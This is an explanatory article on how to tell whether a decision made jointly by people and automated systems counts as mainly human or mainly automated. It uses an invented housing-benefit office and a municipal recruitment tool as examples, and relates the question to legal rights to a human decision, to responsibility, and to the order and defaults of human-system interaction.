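# Human or automated? How to classify decisions made by people and AI systems together

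## What is being classified, and why the label matters

Many organisations now use software to help make decisions about people. A bank runs a loan application through a scoring model before a clerk looks at it, an employer uses software to rank candidates before inviting any of them to interview, and a welfare office checks claims against a model before anyone writes a letter. Regulators, courts and philosophers care whether the resulting decision is the person's or the system's, because many rules and moral demands apply only to automated decisions. The extremes are easy to classify, but it is harder to classify cases in between, where a person and a system both do something that could change the result.

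A decision settles a question that had more than one possible answer, such as whether a family gets housing benefit. A decision process is all the steps from framing that question to acting on the answer, whoever or whatever performs them. In the housing case, the steps include writing the eligibility rules, collecting payslips, checking income, weighing anything unusual, choosing an outcome and sending the letter. A decision process is mixed if at least one human and at least one automated system perform steps that can affect the outcome. An officer who signs every letter unread is still part of a mixed process, because she could have refused to sign one.

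Classifying a decision means looking at the whole process, not just the moment of choice. The online textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the usual comparison between a machine and a single human mind, because hiring, credit and admissions decisions rarely rest with one person. They come out of bureaucracies, with formal rules and many people in prescribed roles, so it was already hard to say who decided before computers were involved. The chapter also points out that automation can enter at different places. Software may apply rules that officials wrote, copy the informal judgements that people made in the past, or find new rules in data, which a human can then apply by hand. Someone who watched only the last step of that process would not see that the rule came from software.

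The process being classified also needs clear boundaries. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. Nobody can classify "the driving" as human or automated without specifying which decision they mean. The same is true of hiring. In the process that *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) models, an AI system ranks the applicants, a meeting draws up a shortlist from the top of the ranking, and a manager picks from the shortlist. People exercise judgement about the candidates who reach the meeting, but no human sees those below the cut-off. The classification therefore differs between applicants for the same vacancy, so the sensible unit to classify is one outcome for one person, together with the steps that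 produced it.

A decision from a mixed process is dominantly human if a human mainly made it, and dominantly automated if a system mainly made it, even though a human took part. These labels are plain descriptions, not technical terms, and both compare the human's contribution with the system's.

By contrast, "solely automated", the phrase used in data protection law, marks a threshold. The UK regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, defines it as the absence of any meaningful human involvement. A decision with some meaningful human involvement is therefore not solely automated, however small the human share. But an officer can contribute something meaningful while the system contributes far more, and the legal phrase doesn't describe that case. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) calls it debatable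 how far Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, applies to decisions that are "largely" rather than "solely" automated.

*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) comes close to the comparative vocabulary. It divides a decision process into three components, each of which can be fully human, fully automated, "mixed but more human", "mixed but more automation", or equally shared. The equally shared category is useful because some decisions may be neither dominantly human nor dominantly automated.

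### A benefit office in three variants

Suppose an office has to decide 1,000 applications for housing benefit. It has trained officers and a system that estimates how likely each applicant is to be ineligible. The law, the staff and the software stay the same, and the office changes only how it uses the officers and the system to make decisions.

In variant A, an officer reads the file, forms a view on whether the applicant qualifies, and then consults the system's risk score, after which she may revise her view. In variant B, the officer opens the file and finds a recommendation to grant or refuse, which she confirms or changes. In variant C, the system decides every application except the ones it flags, and officers decide those.

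The benefit office is invented, but its arrangements resemble ones described in recent research. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes something very like variant B as the dominant way of pairing predictive AI with human experts, in which the system recommends and the human makes the final call. It criticizes this order because the human has to tell good advice from bad after receiving it. It proposes instead that the human and the system each reach an initial decision independently, which is closer to variant A. Variant C resembles the escalation scheme in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), where a system hands its low-confidence cases to a person who may be able to consider further, qualitative information. That scheme involves a trade-off, because the system should perform as well as possible on the cases it keeps but also hand over as few as possible,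 since human effort is limited. If the benefit office's system flags 100 files, the other 900 applicants get an answer that no officer has considered.

*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems for assessing eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them.

Variant A looks dominantly human, but much less so if the officer drops her own view whenever the score disagrees with it. Variant B could go either way, since two officers with identical screens can work differently, one reading each file closely and the other clicking "confirm" down the list. In variant C, the unflagged files look dominantly automated. People decide the flagged files, but the system selected which files those would be.

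### What depends on the label

In practice, the label matters most clearly for a proposed right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, presented this right as an emerging legal response to the worry that machines are displacing human judgement in welfare, employment and bail. *The right to human decision* (2026) reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of it, at least on paper. The paper examines three forms: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decision-making and have a human decide, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision.

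The label first affects how an applicant can contest a decision. An applicant whom the system refused in variant C can ask for a human reviewer with the final say. In variant A, a human has apparently already made the decision, so this right adds nothing to whatever ordinary appeal the applicant has. In variant B, whether she has this right depends on whether the decision is classified as human or automated. The same question arises again at the review. If the reviewer sees the system's recommendation at the top of the file and confirms it, the office has answered a complaint about variant C by offering variant B, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as a human decision.

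People opt out earlier, and they object to the method rather than the result. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) draws this distinction within the GDPR. Article 22(3) gives a right to contest a decision, while Article 22(1) can be read more broadly, as a right to object to automated decision-making as such. It is hard for the benefit office to know what to offer an applicant who objects. Moving her file from variant C to variant B honours the request only if the decisions in variant B are human ones. Variant A is a safer offer, although a strict objector would want nobody to consult the score.

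Exclusion requires nothing from the applicant, because it binds the office in every case. *Position: AI's growing due process problem* argues for excluding AI from decisions that ought to be subject to due process, because current AI cannot guarantee people the reasons for a decision or a fair chance to contest it. *AllotNet* has a narrower rule, under which the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. That rule would bar variant C as it stands, since some unflagged applicants will get refusals. Variant B would formally comply even if the officer read nothing. The effect of a broader exclusion depends on its wording. A ban on any machine involvement rules out even the score in variant A, so there is nothing left to classify. A ban on decisions made mainly by machines allows variant A and forbids most of variant C, but the status of variant B is unclear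 without a test for whether the machine mainly made the decision.

*The right to human decision* acknowledges that the distinction between a "human" and an "AI" decision is not always clear and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. It lists this among several practical challenges to address before anyone implements the right. Huq had already complained in 2020 that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. Governments have therefore endorsed a protection without a settled account of when it applies.

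### Quality, responsibility and control

People often confuse the classification of a decision with other things they care about, such as whether the decision was good. Suppose an officer in variant A misreads a payslip and refuses a family that qualifies, while the system in variant C reads the same payslip correctly and grants the claim. The refusal is dominantly human and the grant dominantly automated, regardless of which decision was correct.

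Quality also does not rise or fall steadily as the human share grows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who get advice from an AI system and fail to notice that its information partly duplicates their own. When the overlap is large, they count the same evidence twice. The assisted human is then never the best arrangement, and the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone. This is a result in a model, but it shows that a larger human share can make decisions better or worse.

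The debate over the right to a human decision assumes that whether a human made a decision is separate from whether the decision is good. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some high-stakes decisions call for a human even when experts would agree with the AI, because a person who merely reports a system's conclusion without endorsing it has not taken the stance of a moral agent. Huq would rather insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). If "human" meant "good", the two could not disagree. According to *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, theorists often make a similar mistake when they conflate the question of who is entitled to decide with fairness, accuracy or efficiency.

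Moral responsibility is also a separate matter. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the argument that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore must never make a management decision. This warning would be pointless if computers couldn't make decisions, so it does not show that they make none. Suppose the manager of the benefit office knows that the system misjudges self-employed applicants and switches on variant C anyway. If a self-employed applicant then gets a wrongful refusal that no officer looked at, the manager is to blame for it, even though the system mainly made the decision.

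People can also be blamed for decisions they had little part in making. Susienka quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warns of "moral crumple zones", people in the loop whose main role is to absorb fault although they control only part of the system. An officer in variant B with two minutes per file could easily become one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Stuart and Kneer that people blame a system less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. This finding concerns how people assign blame rather than who deserves it, but anyone who inferred the decision-maker from the amount of blame would tend to overlook the machine.

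Control is probably the easiest of the three to mistake for the classification, because "a human could have stepped in" sounds much like "a human decided". Baum and Laux distinguish between a human who is a gate, without whose contribution the process produces no output, and one who is a switch, who can interrupt or redirect a process that runs by default. Suppose variant C has a supervisor who watches the refusals on a screen and can stop any letter before it goes out. She sees one refusal, thinks it looks fine and does nothing. On Baum and Laux's analysis, her restraint makes no causal difference to that letter, although her supervision still has a function, because she would have caught a defective one. The system made the decision, even though she could have stopped it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the EU institutions' own data protection authority, lists the idea that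 no automated decision-making takes place if a human supervises the system as a common wrong assumption.

Making the human a gate instead of a switch does not settle the classification either. If every letter in variant B needs a signature, an officer who signs without reading is causally necessary for each of the 1,000 outcomes, and Baum and Laux count her as a gate however routine the signing becomes. But she never uses her power to block, and on any natural reading the system still does most of the deciding.

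What, then, would make a decision mainly the officer's or mainly the system's? There are three criteria to try:

- Division of labour: a decision is more the human's the more of the steps that fix the outcome a human performs.
- Communication: a decision is more the human's the more the exchange between human and system, in its order and form, lets the human reach a view of her own and respond to what the system gives her.
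- Justificatory links: a decision is more the human's the more the outcome rests on reasons that a human holds and could offer for it, beyond the fact that the system produced it.

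## Who does which part of the deciding

Classifying a decision by division of labour, one of the three criteria, means working out who did most of the deciding. It is fairly easy to list the steps and note who performs each, but "most of the deciding" could mean the largest number of steps, the final step, or the steps that left the most room for choice.

### The steps, and two schemes for allocating them

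Deciding a claim in the benefit office takes roughly seven steps. Someone frames the question, such as "does this household qualify?" or "is this claim likely to be fraudulent?" Someone gathers information, such as payslips and a tenancy agreement. Someone generates options, which may include granting the benefit for three months or asking for another document, as well as approving or refusing the claim. Someone evaluates the options against the file, chooses one, and acts on it, for example by sending the letter and starting the payments. Someone may review the decision later, for example because the applicant complains or an auditor pulls the file. The order isn't strict. An officer who finds an odd payslip may go back to gather more information or ask a different question.

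*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers one of several groupings of such steps. It distinguishes four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each type to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a level for each type instead of one overall level. A long-used ten-level scale illustrates the range. At the lowest level the computer offers no help. Around the middle it suggests one option and carries it out if the human approves, and one level higher the human has only a limited time to veto. At the top it decides and acts without regard to the human. If clerks in variant B type in the payslips by hand, automation is low for acquiring information, high for analysing it, and in the middle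 for selecting a decision, because the officer has to confirm what the system recommends.

The other scheme underlies the grades "mixed but more human" and "mixed but more automation". Its three components are roles, which *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* takes from earlier work on collaboration between humans and automation. The moderator supervises the process and keeps it moving. The generator analyses data and builds feasible solutions. The decider picks one of them. For example, a transport manager planning a delivery round by hand acts as moderator when she notices that the current round is unsatisfactory and turns this into a question, such as how to serve every client in a day. She acts as generator when she sketches and compares several routes. If none of them works, she may go back and change the question. She acts as decider when she settles on a route for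 the driver.

The two schemes cover different parts of the list. The four functions begin with information, so they leave out framing the question. The three roles end with the choice, so they leave out acting on it. Neither scheme includes later review. The moderator role is still a useful addition because it gives a name to work that includes flagging a file for an officer, as the system in variant C does.

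Neither scheme classifies the process as a whole. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide, before a system runs, which functions to automate and how far. The grade "mixed but more human" applies to a single role, so a process with a human moderator, an automated generator and an equally shared decider gets three grades and no overall grade.

Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, another researcher in the field, that models of types and levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, so their predictions may not match real-life observations. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warn that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. For example, the chart uses the same box for an officer who "evaluates the claim" in variants A and B, although the officer reads a file in A and checks a recommendation in B.

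### A hiring process in three designs

Any rule for classifying a decision by who does which part needs to be tested on a detailed case. *Transparency as Answerability* provides one from a municipality that was considering a commercial AI recruitment tool. The researchers modeled the process using documents and more than ten hours of interviews with municipal staff and the vendor.

Candidates for senior posts at the municipality send in CVs. A recruiter and the hiring manager separately score every candidate on a four-grade scale against a written profile of what the job requires. They then meet and agree on a shortlist. The shortlisted candidates take a personality test run by an outside firm and attend an interview about their competences. The recruiter checks references and credentials, and the hiring manager makes the final choice on the recruiter's recommendation.

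The tool would change the early part of this process. It removes applicants who lack a mandatory requirement, interviews the others by chat, scores each of their answers, and ranks them. It does not use the CV. For a minority of applicants, a human evaluator rather than the software scores the answers, and at the time of the assessment the recruiter could not tell from the output which applicants these were.

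The researchers modelled three ways of fitting the tool into the process. Minimal integration uses it for intake only. Assessment integration also uses it to replace the separate scoring by the recruiter and the manager. Full integration does both and replaces the shortlisting meeting with a cut-off on the ranking.

| Stage | Minimal integration | Assessment integration | Full integration |
|---|---|---|---|
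| Mandatory requirements | System filters | System filters | System filters |
| First scoring | Recruiter and manager, separately | System scores and ranks | System scores and ranks |
| Shortlisting | Recruiter and manager meet, having scored everyone themselves | Recruiter and manager meet, with the system's ranking in front of them | System applies a cut-off, with no meeting |
| Test, interview, reference checks | People assess the shortlist | People assess the shortlist | People assess only those above the cut-off |
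| Final choice | Hiring manager | Hiring manager | Hiring manager |

The municipality had not installed the tool when the researchers drew these designs, so the designs show who would do what but are not evidence of how the recruiters would have behaved.

### Counting the steps

The crudest rule is to count. If people perform more of the steps than the system, the decision is dominantly human.

Whether people or the system perform more of the steps depends on how finely one divides the process, and nothing in the process determines the right division. *Transparency as Answerability* describes the recruitment tool as one step (an AI assessment), as three (filter, interview, evaluation) and as ten. Under full integration, leaving aside the outside firm's personality test, municipal staff perform three steps: the interview, the reference check and the final choice. If the tool counts as one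 step and the cut-off as another, people perform three steps and the system two. If the tool counts as ten steps, six are automated, three consist of the candidate answering questions, and one is the human evaluator's scoring. With the cut-off added, seven steps are automated and four are performed by staff or the evaluator.

Counting steps on a standard list, such as the seven above, gives every step the same weight, so posting a letter counts as much as refusing a claim. Suppose that in variant C people frame the question, type in the payslips, limit the options to grant and refuse, post the letters and handle complaints, while the system evaluates and chooses. People perform five of the seven steps, so the decision would count as mainly human even if a family's claim was refused without any officer considering the refusal.

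### Looking only at the last step

Many people would instead say that whoever makes the final call makes the decision, and that earlier steps only prepare it. This rule is popular with organisations because it is easy to follow and to show to an auditor. *Does the human still make the decision?*, a blog post by benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, describes a legal instruction to make sure that "decision making is not delegated" to AI, and considers whether keeping the final decision human would satisfy it.

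The hiring manager makes the final choice in all three of the municipality's designs, so all three count as dominantly human. Under full integration, however, an applicant below the cut-off never reaches the manager. *Transparency as Answerability* attributes her exclusion to AI judgement alone, though its account of the tool suggests an exception for the minority of applicants whose answers a human evaluator scored. The manager's later choice between other applicants does not make her rejection a human decision.

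One way to repair the rule is to apply it to each applicant separately. For this applicant, the last step was the cut-off, which a system applied, so her rejection was automated. That is the right answer, and it fits the earlier conclusion that each outcome for each person should be classified separately.

The repaired rule still fails on assessment integration. Under that design, every applicant who meets the mandatory requirements goes to the meeting, where the recruiter and the manager have the last word on each rejection. They also have the last word in the meeting under minimal integration, so the rule can't distinguish the two designs. But under minimal integration both people have scored every applicant beforehand and bring their own opinions, while under assessment integration they start from a ranking. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, whereas departing from it means opening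 an applicant's scored interview and reading it. From this design, *Transparency as Answerability* predicts that the rejections will reflect the AI's judgement more than they would under minimal integration. A conscientious recruiter and manager might prove that prediction wrong, but classifying the decision requires knowing whether they do, which the last step alone doesn't show.

The general reason, according to benjosaur, is that earlier decisions determine the scope of the final one. His example is a public consultation in which a government asks for views on a policy, thousands of people reply, and software sorts the replies into themes. Officials then use those themes to choose a policy. Other themes, equally faithful to the replies, might have made other policies look reasonable. He sensibly cautions in a footnote that a different outcome doesn't prove that the officials lost any power,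 because two teams of human readers would also have found different themes. He instead expects a change in the spread of outcomes over many consultations.

The rule also makes it easy to hand over a decision step by step, because whatever the person still does can count as the real decision. benjosaur imagines someone who lets software remember a friend's birthday, reasoning that the real decision is what to write. Then they let software write the message, reasoning that the real decision is whether to send it. Finally, software sends the message too, and no human step is left.

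### Weighting steps by discretion

A better rule is to weight each step by how much discretion it involves. A step involves discretion to the extent that whoever performs it could defensibly have done it differently and so could have changed the outcome. benjosaur similarly distinguishes normative from non-normative steps. Forwarding a certain kind of report to a certain inbox involves no discretion, so automating it takes no decision away from a person. Summarising a report does involve discretion, because several summaries can be correct but emphasise different things.

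The rule handles the cases that the other two could not. In variant C, the people typing in payslips and posting letters contribute almost nothing, because they could not properly have done otherwise, so the rule classifies the unflagged refusals as dominantly automated. Splitting the recruitment tool into ten steps no longer changes the result, because dividing a step also divides its discretion. Under assessment integration, the scoring has real weight, so the fact that a person has the final say does not alone determine the classification.

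Discretion is harder to apply as a criterion, though, because discretion on paper may be useless in practice. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, asks whether a human makes the decision when a bank employee decides on a loan from a system's output, with no independent information about the applicant. The employee may be free to say no, but Meyer argues that she must have additional information to make any meaningful contribution. It seems right, then, to count only discretion that the person has some basis for using. Gathering information therefore matters more to the classification, even though it looks like a clerical step. An officer who meets the applicant, or can at least telephone her, has a basis for using discretion that the bank employee lacks.

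People may also not use the discretion they have. For example, an officer in variant B may confirm every recommendation without reading the file, and a chart of tasks will not show this.

Another difficulty is that the steps are not independent. Crompton (2021), in *The decision-point-dilemma*, cites research showing that AI decision support can influence its users' decisions, sometimes greatly, and presents this as a problem for responsibility. It also makes the division of labour harder to describe. Suppose the chart assigns evaluation to the officer. She does evaluate the application, but the score she saw a minute earlier has already affected how she reads a gap in the applicant's employment. Her evaluation is then partly the system's work, and it may be impossible to find the point at which the decision was made. Much depends on whether she formed her view before or after seeing the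 score, which is a matter of communication between her and the system.

So weighting by discretion is the best of the three rules, but it gives a reasoned comparison rather than a score. It works well when one side has nearly all the usable discretion, as with the applicants below the cut-off. When both sides have substantial discretion, it mostly helps identify the steps that need a closer look.

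### The people who built the system

Some would object that every automated decision is a human decision made in advance, because people wrote the rules, chose the data and set the threshold.

The facts behind the objection are solid. According to Meyer, developers of a decision-support system choose which data sources to use, whether to go back three months or ten years, which regions to include, what to discard as an outlier, which algorithm to run and how to present its output. These choices can change results a great deal. In one experiment that Meyer reports, twenty-nine research groups used the same data to determine whether darker-skinned soccer players receive more red cards. The groups used twenty-one different combinations of control variables, and about two-thirds of them found a significant effect in the expected direction. In another experiment Meyer reports, seventy groups analysed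 the same brain-imaging data, no two with the same workflow, and reached very different results. These were research groups, but a software vendor building a risk score faces the same kind of choices.

According to *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, the more of a process an organisation automates, the more trade-offs its analysts must settle in advance. Reopening them on each run would lose the time that automation was supposed to save. For example, analysts asked for the "best" delivery route usually look for the shortest or quickest one, and rarely consider where the driver would like to stop for lunch. An analyst who chooses distance as the goal affects every route the software plans.

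So designers influence outcomes. Whether they make the decisions is another matter, and a distinction from Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, helps here. Alrawashdeh's essay argues for a limit on what computers should decide, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions are original, meaning that they require independent and often creative thinking. Others are derivative, meaning that they implement or conform to an earlier original decision. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when he applies them.
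2. If someone in a legitimate role makes a derivative decision correctly and it turns out badly, responsibility traces back to whoever made the original decision.
3. To hold someone responsible is to have attitudes such as resentment or gratitude towards them, and these are appropriate only towards moral agents.
4. Computers are not moral agents and never will be, unless someone builds one that is conscious and feels pain and pleasure, because a moral agent has to grasp the weight of moral reasons.
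5. If a computer made an original decision, there would therefore be nobody to hold responsible for it.
6. Holding people responsible matters too much to give up for efficiency. Victims need to be able to tell a wrongdoer that he has wronged them, and public recognition of an injustice often depends on it.
7. Computers should therefore make only derivative decisions, and only where a person stands behind the original one and accepts responsibility for what the computer does.

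Alrawashdeh supports the second premise with a hospital case. A triage nurse follows the hospital's guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, because patients of her age and sex rarely have heart trouble. She has a heart attack while waiting. The nurse did his job properly, so if the guidelines were flawed, the fault lies with the people who wrote them.

The classification of decisions doesn't depend on the fourth premise, which philosophers would dispute, as would anyone who thinks that a grasp of moral reasons doesn't require consciousness. The first two premises are enough to answer the objection, because only responsibility traces back from the nurse to the guideline writers. The nurse still decided where in the queue to place this patient, just as the referee still decides whether to give the penalty. In the same way, developers can be responsible for their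 system's decision to refuse.

The objection also has an implausible consequence. If writing the rule amounted to making every decision under it, parliament would decide every housing benefit claim, and no officer would ever have decided one, with or without software.

Designers can't supply everything that a person handling the case would. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* describes practitioners as having something like Aristotle's practical wisdom, a knowledge of borderline cases and exceptions that they gain by handling them and that analysts can't fully extract in interviews. Even more of this knowledge is missed when one product serves many offices, because the future users disagree with each other, some of them have not been hired yet, and the analysts have to make do with pilot groups or imaginary typical users. The people who made the choices in advance may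 never have met a case like the one being decided.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Alrawashdeh's examples all involve rules that someone wrote down. Older decision-support systems consisted of such rules, which, as Meyer explains, developers had elicited from experts. In a learned system, by contrast, developers choose the data and what to predict, and training produces the rule.

Suppose training leads the benefit office's system to give a higher risk score to anyone who has moved house twice in a year. When the system scores such an applicant, its output looks derivative because it applies an existing rule, but nobody ever considered whether moving house should count against people. The rule came from a training run, which took place because someone decided to train a model on ten years of past claims.

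If the developers looked at how the model treats people who move and approved of it, it is fair to say that they made the rule by choosing the method and accepting the result. Often they won't have done so. Meyer notes that analysts make many choices without necessarily evaluating how each one affects the results, and that the output of deep learning is often hard to understand intuitively. Approval can also go out of date. Google Flu Trends, a model that predicted seasonal flu from search terms, worked well at first but later greatly overestimated the number of cases. Developers who approved it early on would have approved a model that later behaved quite differently.

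Saying instead that the system itself made an original decision would stretch Alrawashdeh's term, because an original decision requires independent thinking. Whether training a model involves independent thinking is a large question to settle just to classify a benefit claim.

It is probably more accurate to say that nobody made an original decision about people who move house. Alrawashdeh's distinction holds for rules that people wrote or knowingly adopted, but it doesn't cover every case, and tracing responsibility back to a person may lead only to someone who chose a training method. There was more than one defensible way to treat people who move, and one of them took effect without any human choosing it, so that discretion can't be counted on the human side of the division of labour.

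Both kinds of rule can occur in a single product. When the municipality's recruitment tool rejects an applicant who lacks a mandatory qualification, it applies a requirement that people chose for that job. Its scoring of free-text answers is different. *Transparency as Answerability* asks how that scoring works, but the model of the tool contains no details of the step that would answer the question. The model may be incomplete, or the step may be an opaque language model with little more to find.

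### Human policies, automated cases

The objection about designers is partly true. A policy and a decision about one person are separate decisions and can have different labels.

Suppose the benefit rules exclude any household with savings above a fixed limit. The system reads the bank statements, finds one household over the limit and refuses the claim. The policy is human because people chose the limit. The refusal is dominantly automated because the system took every step that concerned this household, even though very little was left to decide. If a clerk had applied the same limit by hand, the refusal would have been dominantly human with just as little discretion, since the labels depend on each side's share of the deciding and not on how much there was to decide. That small amount of discretion can still matter. For example, the applicant may be looking after some of the money for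 a relative, and only someone dealing with this household could notice.

Conversely, officers make human decisions under a largely automated policy when they apply by hand a rule that software found in data. Variant C with a learned risk score is less human at both levels than the savings limit. The office chose to use a score and set the threshold, but training determined most of how the score distinguishes between applicants, and the system applied the result.

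The two levels differ in whether anyone had the particular case in mind. benjosaur imagines programming his calendar to tell him, on a friend's birthday, that he should message her. The calendar delivers the instruction, but the wish behind it seems to be his, because he was thinking of this friend and this date when he programmed it. The people who set the savings limit, by contrast, had no particular person in mind.

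Setting a policy can be hard to distinguish from deciding individual cases when the policy covers only a few people. If the hiring manager decides, before anyone has applied, that the top twenty in the ranking will be interviewed, she has set a policy. If she later looks at the finished ranking, thinks that numbers sixteen to twenty look weak, and changes the cut-off to fifteen, she has decided about five particular people, even though she enters just one number in both cases.

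The applicant needs a different remedy for each of the two levels. If she complains that the system misread her bank statement, she is contesting an automated decision, which an officer can correct by reading the statement. The limit is a human decision, so if she thinks it is unfair, having a person review her file will not change it.

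## What passes between human and system

Two benefit offices can divide the steps between officer and system in the same way and still differ in who decides, because the officer and system communicate differently. For example, the officer in one office may evaluate the claim before she sees the system's recommendation, while the officer in the other evaluates it only afterwards. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, note that the long-used levels of automation are contentious partly because they leave out how human and machine interact.

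Four features of the exchange matter for the classification: its order, direction, content and default (what happens if the human does nothing). Variant B, where the officer confirms or changes a recommendation, is a good test case because the office can alter each feature without reassigning any step between the officer and the system.

### Order

The office could hide the recommendation until the officer has entered her provisional answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this a human-first workflow and the original variant B an AI-first one. In a human-first workflow, the office has a record of what the officer thought before the system could affect her. If she entered "grant" and then switched to "refuse", an auditor can ask her why. In an AI-first workflow, her agreement with the system looks the same whether she worked out the answer herself or adopted the system's. *From Evidence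 to Decision* reports that in earlier experiments, people were faster and more confident when they saw the AI's advice first, but less likely to follow bad advice when they answered first.

Having the human answer first doesn't guarantee an independent view, because an officer who knows that the system's recommendation comes next may enter a careless guess. In a third option, neither side begins with an answer. *How parents derive their informed role preferences for end-of-life medical decision-making* describes a "shared deliberation" model in which physicians and parents discuss the prognosis, the options and their values before anyone proposes a decision.

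*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) shows that researchers have rarely tested anything so open-ended. It reviews 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions and sorts the 131 interaction sequences in them into patterns.

| Pattern | What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The person sees the problem and the system's answer together | 67 |
| AI-follow | The person gives a provisional answer, then sees the system's | 28 |
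| Request-driven | The person has to ask for the system's answer or for further information | 25 |
| Secondary | The system supplies information that does not itself answer the question | 16 |
| User-guided adjustment | The person corrects or changes what the system works with | 9 |
| Delegation | One side can hand the decision to the other | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The system asks for information over several rounds, then gives its answer | 6 |

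One sequence can contain several patterns, so the counts overlap. They come from user studies published between 2013 and June 2023, and workplaces may have a different mix of patterns, especially now that so many people use chat assistants.

### Direction

In variant B the officer receives a recommendation but can't reply to it. Suppose the office adds a comment box, and the officer writes that a large payment in March was one-off redundancy money. The system recalculates and reports that the household's income now falls below the limit, but that the tenancy agreement has expired. She obtains the new agreement and enters it.

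Irons and colleagues would call the original arrangement augmentation and the new one collaboration, terms they take from a framework presented in *A2C* (2024). In automation, the framework's third mode, the system completes the task, including the decision. In augmentation, it gives information or a recommendation to a human, who is ultimately responsible for deciding. In collaboration, human and system go back and forth for a sustained period until they reach a decision. Unlike in augmentation, information flows in both directions. Each round also builds on the last, with both sides adapting what they do to what they have just received, so an officer who presses "recalculate" five times on the same data is not collaborating.

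These modes don't establish who decides. Augmentation is defined on the assumption that the human does, so an office can't prove that its decisions are human by calling its software augmentation. The definition of collaboration doesn't specify who decides.

Still, one-way advice limits what the person receiving it can contribute. *Shared decision‐making for older adults with cardiovascular disease* describes a close parallel in medicine, the paternalistic approach, in which the clinician works out the best course and presents it to the patient. Even a well-informed patient can do little except refuse. The article defends this approach where only one course is reasonable, such as advising a smoker with angina to stop smoking. Similarly, an officer's inability to respond to the system matters little when a claim is obviously valid, but much more when the claim is borderline and something she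 knows could change the recommendation.

### Content

The system can send the officer a score, a ranked list, or evidence and arguments about the claim. If her screen shows only a risk score of 0.82, she can follow it or ignore it, but she has nothing to check. A ranked list might show that this claim is the twelfth riskiest of 1,000, which helps her decide which file to open first but not whether the applicant qualifies. If the screen shows that the rent in the tenancy agreement is £200 higher than the rent on the bank statements, she can call the landlord to check.

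How much a score leaves the human to decide also depends on who receives it. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* counts a risk category for gestational diabetes as secondary assistance, because the clinicians who see it still have to work out what to do. Of the 16 tasks with this pattern, 11 required expertise. An experienced benefit officer can also treat a risk score as assistance, but the score is effectively the decision when a temporary worker has instructions to refuse everything above 0.8.

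*From Evidence to Decision* describes a proposal by Miller, called evaluative AI, to move away from both AI-first and human-first recommendations. The system helps the person test hypotheses, for example by showing the evidence for and against "this household qualifies". The officer draws the conclusion, but the system still selects the evidence. Her ability to look beyond that selection depends partly on what *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) calls friction, the difficulty of getting new information that might be relevant. She is more likely to call the landlord if the phone number is on the screen than if another department has to release it.

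A system can also present evidence with its recommendation, as happened in 81% of the AI-first sequences in the review. We can't tell from the exchange alone whether such explanations give the officer reasons of her own, which is a question about justification.

### Default

Suppose the system drafts a refusal letter on Monday. If the officer is a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms, the letter goes out on Friday unless she stops it. If she is a gate, it waits for her approval. The two defaults may hardly differ if she reads the file on Tuesday. They differ most when officers are busy, because she may never open the file. As a switch, she would then let through a refusal that the system decided. As a gate, she would leave the case undecided, and the delay may be bad enough for a family that owes rent.

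*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses two accidents under opposite defaults. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. The car drove itself unless the employee at the wheel intervened, and it had not required the employee to do anything for 19 minutes. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before it, which is about human reaction time. The employee, who was looking down, could in principle have braked at any moment, but the system determined the car's course almost until the impact.

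The fire alarm at Notre-Dame Cathedral in 2019 had the opposite default. It alerted an employee on his third day in the job but didn't specify where the fire was. French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, so a guard had to go and look, and he climbed to the wrong attic. Nobody called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alert. People decided when to call, though they handled it badly, with poor information and little training.

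### A human in the loop or an AI in the loop

Organisations often describe a mixed process as having a "human in the loop". Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems described this way are mislabelled. They reserve the phrase for systems in which the AI decides and people supply input. In their example, a person may correct a video recommender's inappropriate suggestion, but the system weighs that correction and chooses what to show.

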